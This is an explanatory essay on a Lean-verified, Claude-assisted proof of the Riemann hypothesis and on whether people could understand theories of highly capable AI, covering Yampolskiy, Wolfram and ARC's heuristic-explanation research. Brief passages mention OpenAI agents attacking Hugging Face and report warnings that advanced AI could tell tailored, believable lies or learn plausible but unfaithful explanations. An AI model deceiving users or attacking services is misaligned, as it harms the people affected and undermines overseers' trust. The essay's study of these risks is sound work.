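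## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one yet understands in full

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, endorsed a statement that the proof is correct. Mathematicians now have the result but not yet the reasons for it, much as grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves without being able to give a rule for them.

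### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a trillion, for which the formula estimates about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

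In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann thought all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

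The real parts matter because the largest of them sets the exponent of the error. If one zero had a real part of 0.8, the error would sometimes grow roughly as fast as x^0.8. If they are all 1/2, then for any x above 2,657 the error is smaller than

√x · ln x / 8π

For a trillion this comes to 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent of the primes.

In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the formula's estimate is sometimes too low. In every range that anyone has counted, it is slightly too high, and a forecaster might reasonably extend that trend. Counting primes could never have settled the question, because the estimate probably first falls too low near 10^316, far beyond any possible count.

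### How Lean checks a proof

Every step in a Lean proof must cite the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. Suppose an earlier theorem says that if a prime divides a × b, it divides a or b. To apply it to 7, the author must prove that 7 is prime and that 7 divides a × b. If either proof is missing, Lean rejects the step. A small program called the kernel makes these checks, and every chain of theorems must lead back to definitions and a few axioms. Like any language model, Claude can make plausible mistakes, but the kernel should reject a proof that contains a mistaken step.

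The kernel could have a bug of its own. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these are unlikely to share a bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers used Lean's official kernel and several other checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the files, in case the originals contained code that could interfere with the checks.

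An author can also add an axiom or leave a placeholder for an unfinished step, either to cheat or by mistake. Lean can expose both by listing everything a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports. One of these axioms lets mathematicians pick a member from any collection that is not empty. Dozens of other people rebuilt the code without finding an error.

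### Whether Alpöge proved the right theorem

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Someone could define a function that always equals 1, name it "zeta" and prove that all its zeros have a real part of 1/2. Lean would accept the proof, because the function has no zeros and therefore no counterexamples.

Press accounts disagreed about whether outsiders had ruled out a mistake of this kind. On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* warned that reviewers would need to compare the theorem with the famous problem, and that checking could take weeks. A day later, Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* (2026) still described this work as yet to be done. The joint statement, as quoted by Mint, settles the matter because the verifiers certify that "both the statement and the proof"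 are correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

That leaves the question of whether Mathlib's version is right, and only a person can answer it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described this version 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody wrote it to suit his proof. In ordinary notation it reads:

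if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The exception for 1 is needed because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ a value even at 1, where it is undefined in ordinary mathematics. A number theorist can read this line and the definition of ζ without reading the other 17 million lines. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested the proof against statements that look quite different from the hypothesis but were already known to be equivalent to it. Those tests would probably have exposed a faulty definition of ζ.

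### What Alpöge understood of his own proof

Alpöge chose the general approach, which descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis that concerns curves over finite number systems, where counting wraps around as it does in modular addition. To limit the number of points on a curve, N, he built a function that is zero at each point many times over, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when repeated ones count separately. If it is zero m times at each of the N points, then

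N ≤ d/m

With a degree of 120 and ten zeros at each point, the curve can have at most 12 points.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, which is a point where a function and its slope are both zero, because a number such as 7 has no slope. The new proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is about √X when the proof deals with primes up to X. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as expecting the length to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

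A toy inequality shows how that length might produce the right answer. In the real proof, the benefit of the chain grows in proportion to its length and the cost grows with the square of its length. Suppose that a chain of m lifts limits an error R by

mR ≤ X + m²

so that R is at most X/m + m. For X = 10,000, a chain of 10 limits the error to 1,010, a chain of 100 limits it to 200, and a chain of 1,000 limits it to 1,010 again. The best length is √X, which gives an error of at most 2√X. The hypothesis requires an error of about this size.

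Alpöge could explain this much, but according to Hindustan Times, he wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He relied on the Lean code to settle any doubts and said he intended to learn the argument and write it up properly.

Alpöge also wrote that a full written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Several outlets repeated the figure as fact, and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was still doing so in December. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November Alpöge said the page count was a joke and apologised. He also conceded that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material, so its length makes the argument look harder than it is.

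### Reactions to the proof

The result surprised even mathematicians who had followed the year's progress. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford is quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* as saying that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the full result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

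Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist also at Oxford, was at first 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof. After the checks, he said he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

Eugenia Cheng, whose article The Week summarises, goes further and doubts that such a proof is mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison works for people who value the problem for the thinking it demands, but it leaves out those who needed the answer. Mathematicians had proved a great many theorems by assuming the hypothesis or its generalised form. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form for a large family of functions related to ζ, so many of these theorems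 now hold unconditionally.

Other benefits will have to wait until people understand the argument. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeats a remark by Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". The Lean certificate alone does not complete that dictionary.

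The same problem had arisen in October, when OpenAI's model proved a case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. A specialist doubted that anyone understood the proof. OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once that month, far more than the few experts in each field could absorb quickly. If no one understands a machine-written proof and it has no formal version, there is also reason to doubt that it is correct.

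### The four-colour theorem and proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have argued about proofs like this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. They assumed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, they showed that a four-colouring of a smaller map could be turned into one for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption. This second step took over 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could check all of it by hand.

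The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is convincing, can in principle be formalised, and can be surveyed, meaning that a person can check every step. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians had to trust that the computer had worked correctly, which is a belief about the outcome of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means accepting that some mathematical knowledge rests on experience, as knowledge in physics does.

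Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and that an argument can be a proof whether or not people can survey it. Ordinary mathematics also relies on experience more than Tymoczko's account suggests. The classification of finite simple groups, which the field accepted in the early 1980s, fills thousands of pages in hundreds of articles. Most mathematicians who use it trust its authors and referees, who can also make mistakes.

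Tymoczko seems right that people accept the Riemann proof on evidence about how machines behaved, but this evidence is now much better than it was in 1976. A false step would go unnoticed only if bugs in every independent checker hid it, whereas a single tired referee can miss an error in a long paper. Georges Gonthier gave the four-colour theorem similar support in 2005 by completing a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

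Appel and Haken, however, understood their plan and left a long series of similar cases to the computer, whereas in November 2026 many of the Riemann proof's new ideas were in the part that nobody had read.

Even a human author can lose track of a proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a proof of his that he did not think he could rebuild in his head, Quanta Magazine reported in 2021. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the subject well enough to check it, and the Lean users confirmed after half a year that it was correct.

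### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge predicted that others would soon simplify his argument, and they did. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter Lean versions that prove the same main theorems. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter of the two and found no errors. He and others have begun to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. The table combines figures from Techno-Science and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (2026).

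| Version | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Checked |
| Sernau's readable Lean proof | About 300,000 lines | Checked |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | About 76,000 lines | Checked |
| Account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | No full review by people |
| Account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | No full review by people |
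| Account by Rubinstein | 265 pages | Incomplete |

At 40 lines a page, the compact version would still fill 1,900 pages, and Lean code is hard to read. But anyone who simplifies the proof can rerun the checkers after each change, so they are unlikely to break it without noticing.

Rubinstein has also explained the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,024 can only be zero. Similarly, the proof builds mathematical objects that are divisible by very high powers of primes, then compares this divisibility with limits on how small the objects can be. If the error in counting primes were too large, the two requirements would contradict each other. A specialist can follow this outline, but several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily understand.

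AI wrote much of the longer accounts, and Rubinstein used three AI systems for his. No kernel checks an explanation in ordinary language, so a fluent but mistaken passage could mislead readers even though the theorem is true.

Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced an extension of the method to other functions of the same type. The extension's Lean code compiles but depends on three additional axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so the extension is less secure than Alpöge's result.

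Mathematicians can read a rival proof in the usual way, but nobody has established that it is correct. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of about 940 pages without AI. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) describes the draft as the result of 12 years of work by two people, though other accounts name only Masullo. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

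The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether Alpöge qualifies. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the institute had drawn up its rules before such AI existed. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. No journal had yet published a complete readable account, so the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

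### What carries over to a theory of AI

People can use the Riemann hypothesis without following its proof. With the error formula given earlier, anyone can work out that the estimate of the number of primes below 10^24 is wrong by at most about 2.2 trillion, out of roughly 18 billion trillion. A theory of AI might be useful in the same way. Suppose a machine found a short formula for how often a model trained by a given recipe would break a rule, but the proof was too long for anyone to read. If the proof passed the checkers, a developer could apply the formula to a new recipe before training a model with it.

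A proof about a finished network could be as certain as Alpöge's if it concerned only the network's arithmetic. The weights are exact numbers, and a theorem could cover the network's output for every input of some precisely defined kind. The hard part is stating a theorem that people care about. The Riemann hypothesis has a one-line formal statement whose meaning number theorists agree on, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user. With a poor definition, a proof that a model never deceives users would be as useless as a proof of the hypothesis that defined the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere.

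A theory of AI also has to match the world. The zeta function is defined mathematically, so a proof about it doesn't depend on facts about the world. But a prediction about a model in use depends on assumptions about, for instance, its training data, the software around it and what its users will ask. Lean can check whether the prediction follows from those assumptions, but not whether they are true.

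Newton's theory of gravity had a problem of this kind. In 1859, Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory predicted. He had found Neptune by assuming Newton's theory was right, so he again proposed an unseen planet, but this one did not exist. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Lean could have verified every step of Newton's derivation without revealing the fault, which astronomers found by measuring Mercury's position.

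## Whether people could understand a theory of far more capable systems

A developer who relied on a machine-proved formula for an AI system's behaviour would still not understand the system. Several writers argue that nobody could understand an AI system far more capable than people.

### Predicting the choices of something smarter

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to have proved that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. By a superintelligence he means a system smarter than any person. The proof has four steps:

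1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The third step is the weak one, because it ignores how the person makes the prediction. Someone who is bad at chess can predict a chess program's next move by running a copy of the program, or in principle by working through its instructions with pencil and paper. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. The prediction would be exact, but we wouldn't say that this person plays chess as well as Deep Blue.

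Under this reply, we can predict the system only by running it, which a predictive theory is supposed to avoid. Yampolskiy's conclusion probably holds for someone who has to predict every decision without tools or extra time, but for that person it is nearly true by definition.

His conclusion also covers only exact actions. Yampolskiy concedes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, though not which moves it would make. With Elo ratings, a forecaster can put a number on the result. If an engine's rating is 800 points above its opponent's, its expected score in a game is

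1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 0.99

A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast. Yampolskiy also quotes people who think we could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests working out which values its makers are likely to give it, since it would then shape the world to suit those values. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, would start by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

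Chess is an easy case because everyone knows the engine's goal. Ajeya Cotra knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face but was still wrong about what they were trying to get from it. How a system reaches its goal also matters more outside chess. In chess, any legal sequence of moves that wins is a good one, but Yampolskiy points out that most ways of reaching a desirable state of the world are unsafe or have harmful side effects. Predicting that a system will achieve its goal is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

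Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which showed in 1953 that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as produce a certain output. But people can still settle the question for individual programs. ARC did something similar for its 10-parameter network when it worked out from the weights which inputs would cause mistakes.

Some things can't be predicted, however intelligent the predictor. Heninger and Johnson, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days. An AI system that acts in the world will often encounter chaotic systems, so nobody, including the AI system itself,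 could predict exactly what it will do far ahead. Averages are often easier to predict, so a forecaster can say how often it rains in June without knowing whether it will rain on a certain day next June.

### Accurate explanations and simple ones

Even if people cannot predict a superintelligence, it might explain its decisions to them afterwards. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. A full explanation would list every fact and weight, which would help nobody. A short one might mention only the two most important facts, but the decision might have been different without the other 98.

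This matters more for some applicants than for others. Suppose the network adds up points for and against, and approves the loan if the total is above zero.

| Applicant | Two main facts | Other 98 facts | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 | Approve |
| B | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Refuse |

The short explanation is good enough for A, because the facts it leaves out would have to count more than eight times as heavily to change the result, but it implies the wrong decision for B. A short explanation can therefore be useful if it comes with an estimate of how much it leaves out, although that is harder to measure in a real network, where the facts interact. Yampolskiy's standard of 100 per cent accuracy would also rule out Boyle's law, which is only approximately true of real gases.

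He supports his claim with an argument from data compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. Similarly, some decisions must have no exact explanation shorter than a full description. This proves that such decisions are possible, but not that trained networks make many of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a network's internal complexity typically falls when it groks, as the networks that learned modular addition did, so training can make a network easier to compress.

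Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. That would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. But a calculator with a 12-digit display can multiply about 10²⁴ pairs of numbers, and a child who has learned long multiplication understands what it does with all of them.

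Yampolskiy's comparison with children is harder to dismiss. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults simplify or make something up, and he thinks a superintelligence would have to do the same for us. He suggests that any idea that takes an IQ above 250 to grasp would be out of our reach. That number means little, because IQ scores rank people against one another and no population is large enough to calibrate a score of 250. Adults may still be unable to follow some explanations, however patient the teacher is. But the five-year-old can learn the biology ten years later, and it is not obvious whether adults would need only more time and teaching or an ability they can never acquire.

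### How complex a trained network has to be

Other writers attribute the difficulty to the system rather than to the people trying to understand it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that AI researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, and that methods based on search and learning overtake those systems as computing power grows. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

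This is advice about how to build AI, and the success of large language models supports it. But it doesn't imply that people can't understand what a system has learned. Nanda's team found that networks trained on modular addition had learned to use trigonometry, which nobody had built into them.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram connects machine learning with what he calls computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if no method gets the result faster than carrying out every step. Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule.

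In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If a row starts with a single black cell, anyone who knows the shortcut can predict that after 1,024 steps it will have only two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the start. Rule 30 is almost as simple. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. The resulting pattern looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether there is a shortcut for calculating its middle column.

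According to Wolfram Media, which publishes his essay as a book, Stephen Wolfram finds that very simple rule-based systems can learn, and that learning draws on the complexity these rules naturally produce rather than on careful engineering. On this view, there may be no short explanation of why a trained network works.

The prize shows how hard it is to prove that no shortcut exists, even for a rule that fits in one sentence. Some irreducible systems can also be predicted on a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems without the small details. A developer can find out what a model does with one input by running it. A theory is more useful for working out how often the model would go wrong over billions of inputs, and there may be a shortcut to that rate even if there is none to the individual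 outputs.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, ask how briefly a skill can be described. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. People have written instructional books about it for centuries, and a player who has learned any small number of rules still has a great deal left to learn. Researchers had also tried to compress networks that recognise objects in photographs, and could not easily get below about 100,000 numbers. A person could read that many numbers in about 28 hours, at one per second, and still not understand how the network recognises objects.

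Lillicrap and Kording think the world is hard to summarise. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that knows them all has to store them separately.

They also doubt the comparison with gases, which gives other researchers hope for simple laws of deep learning. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of experiences from years ago. The weights in a network seem to resemble brain cells in both respects.

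This argument is strong when applied to what a network knows, but weaker when applied to how it works. A library's contents have no short summary, yet a librarian can explain how to find any book. A language model might use one mechanism to retrieve thousands of unrelated facts, and someone who wants to know whether it will deceive users may not need those facts. A large network's overall activity can also be simple. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 units whose activity can be captured with six numbers, though that network was linear and its connections forced the activity to be this simple.

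Lillicrap and Kording think researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. They also consider it possible that people will never understand trained networks but that a future AI will.

### Understanding the recipe but not the result

People understand the code that produces a trained network's weights, although nobody can put the weights themselves into words. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn the architecture, objective and learning rule in a course, and engineers who know them can design new variants.

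People might understand how training turns a recipe and data into a system with certain abilities and habits, yet not understand what goes on inside any particular system. Learning mechanics is a theory of training, and its equations don't get longer as networks get larger. If the makers of a far more capable system used a recipe as short as today's, people might understand the theory of its training about as well as they would for a small model.

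The recipe includes the data, though, which doesn't fit on a few screens. A computer could measure the properties of the data that the theory requires, as Cagnetta's team did when it measured two properties of text and put them into a formula. People would understand the law while a machine applied it to more text than anyone could read. Astronomers similarly understand Newton's law of gravity but use computers to calculate where the planets will be in a thousand years.

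Two numbers were enough to predict how fast the loss falls. To predict that training on insecure code would make a model hostile, a theory would presumably need some measurement of the characters in the model's original training text. Nobody knows whether a few numbers would be enough for that. If the prediction depended on most of the detail in the data, people would understand little about the model's behaviour from a simple learning rule.

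People could also stop understanding how AI systems are trained. Researchers at Anthropic already rely heavily on AI to develop new models. An AI system might find a training method that works better than existing ones but takes far more than a few screens to describe. Developers could insist on methods they can read, though the resulting models might perform worse.

### Whether some truths are closed to human minds

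The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that there are truths people can never understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so he sees no reason to think that people can grasp everything. His main example is consciousness. Introspection reveals only our experiences and examining a brain reveals only its cells, so McGinn argues that neither method can give us the concept that would connect the two, although the connection is a natural one.

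The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument starts from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He reasons that people can follow any program step by step, so a more intelligent being could differ from them only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to get more of both.

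But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second would take about 440 years, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that token. Deutsch could reply that this is a calculation, not an explanation, and that a good explanation would be much shorter. That reply assumes a short explanation exists, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt.

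McGinn's argument about consciousness does not carry over well to neural networks either. Researchers can read every weight and record every step of a network's arithmetic, so they don't face the gap he describes between introspection and observing the brain. If they fail to understand a network, the more likely cause is the amount of detail, or a concept they lack and might still learn. People, unlike rats and monkeys, can also write down a partial answer for the next generation to improve. A theory of these systems could still be beyond human understanding, but consciousness, McGinn's best example, gives little reason to expect that.

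No single result could settle the dispute. People who fail to understand something today may understand it next year, and a success shows only that people could understand that one idea. When Alpöge announced his 17-million-line proof, it was too long for anyone to read, but five days later his colleagues had a version less than 0.5% of that length.

Researchers could learn more by training networks of increasing size on the same task and giving teams of people a fixed time to explain each one. Other people would then use the explanations to predict the networks' answers to new inputs. If their accuracy fell as the networks grew but recovered whenever the teams had more time or better tools, that would support Deutsch. If accuracy instead stopped improving well short of perfect, whatever help people had, while a machine did much better with the same explanations, that would support McGinn.

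ARC's researchers fully understood a tiny network with 10 parameters but only partly understood one with 432, which is a little evidence that people understand networks less well as they get larger. It doesn't show whether the researchers could fully understand the larger one with more effort. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves probably learned something that nobody could name, but they had too little time to show how much more people could learn.

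### Explanations for a machine to use

ARC has largely given up on finding explanations that people can understand. According to its *Competing with sampling* (2025), neural networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. ARC therefore wants explanations written in a formal language. These may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would use them to estimate how often the network does something, such as cause a catastrophe.

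Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the algorithm can multiply the probabilities and get 1 in 10¹⁸. It needs only a few million test runs to estimate the three probabilities. Without the explanation, a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the catastrophe once.

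A proof would be more certain than such an estimate, and Lean could check it. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, so it tends to be either extremely long or too weak to be useful.

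ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess because nobody knows of any pattern in them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and noted that no formal framework existed for checking such arguments.

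ARC proposes to score these explanations by how many bits of surprise they remove, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Its example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, and each could have produced TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise without an explanation is 256 bits. ARC adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains.

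| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one of its inputs is TRUE, which happens three-quarters of the time with random inputs. Noticing this gate removes more than half the surprise. The last explanation removes all of it, because if the two halves are opposites, one of them is always TRUE. ARC hopes an algorithm could search for explanations with a low total, so nobody would have to judge whether they make sense.

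ARC has had some success with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. For a single unit that turns negative values into zero, and whose input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method describes the values in each layer by their averages, correlations and more complicated statistics, and calculates each layer's description from the previous one.

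In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. A random sample of that size would nearly always contain no such event. The method also answers part of Wolfram's argument, since it provides a shortcut to the average of a network's outputs even though there may be no shortcut to the individual outputs.

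But random networks haven't learned anything, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge. Jacob Hilton reports in his talk *Low probability estimation* that for language models with one to four layers, the best methods that ignore a model's internal workings still beat methods that use them. ARC has opened a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest is also about random networks.

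ARC expects that it will have to build the explanation of a trained network during training, because the finished weights may not be enough to recover it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it. If someone scrambled a network this way, no machine could recover the explanation from its weights in a practical amount of time. ARC accepts that finding an explanation might take as much computing as training the network. It thinks avoiding catastrophe easily justifies the extra computing, but companies may be unwilling to double their training budgets.

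A larger problem is that ARC's algorithm might not be able to check the explanation it uses. Lean rejects a proof with a false step, but ARC does not think its explanations need to be verifiable. The algorithm would have to rely on the process that produced them during training. An estimate could also change if someone later pointed out a connection that the explanation had missed. Even if everything worked, people would get a probability of catastrophe without learning the reason for it.

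The plan is also far from complete. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher speaking only for himself writes that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants and does not fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use a network's learned structure. He says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious project that tests the assumptions researchers already make when they interpret networks.

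### Summaries written by AI

An AI system could instead summarize the theory or network in terms people can follow. This already happens on a small scale. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, and mathematicians are using AI to produce readable accounts of the Riemann proof. Summaries are much easier to produce than ARC's explanations, but they leave things out by design. Readers also need to know whether a summary gives the real reasons for what a system does, which may be less convincing than invented ones.

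Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell people highly believable lies, tailored to what each of them can understand. A system could also mislead people without intending to. If developers train it on people's ratings of its explanations, and people prefer explanations that sound plausible, it will learn to sound plausible.

People can test a summary of a system without understanding the system itself. If an AI claims that a neural network that approves loans decides mainly on income and debt, they can use those two facts to predict its decisions on new applicants. They can also change the income on a rejected application and see whether the decision changes. The second test matters because income may only be correlated with the facts the network uses, in which case the summary would predict well but give the wrong reason.

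Researchers can also check whether a description changes when the evidence changes slightly. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this check to labels for neurons. It draws many new samples from the same set of test examples, finds the best label for each sample and counts how often each label is best. Suppose "dog" is best in 62 of 100 samples, "wolf" in 25 and "fur" in 13. If the researcher wants labels that cover at least 80 of the samples, the method reports "dog" and "wolf" without determining which is right. But a stable label can still be wrong. If the test examples contained cats and cars but no pool tables, every sample might support "cats and cars" for a neuron that really responds to a V shape.

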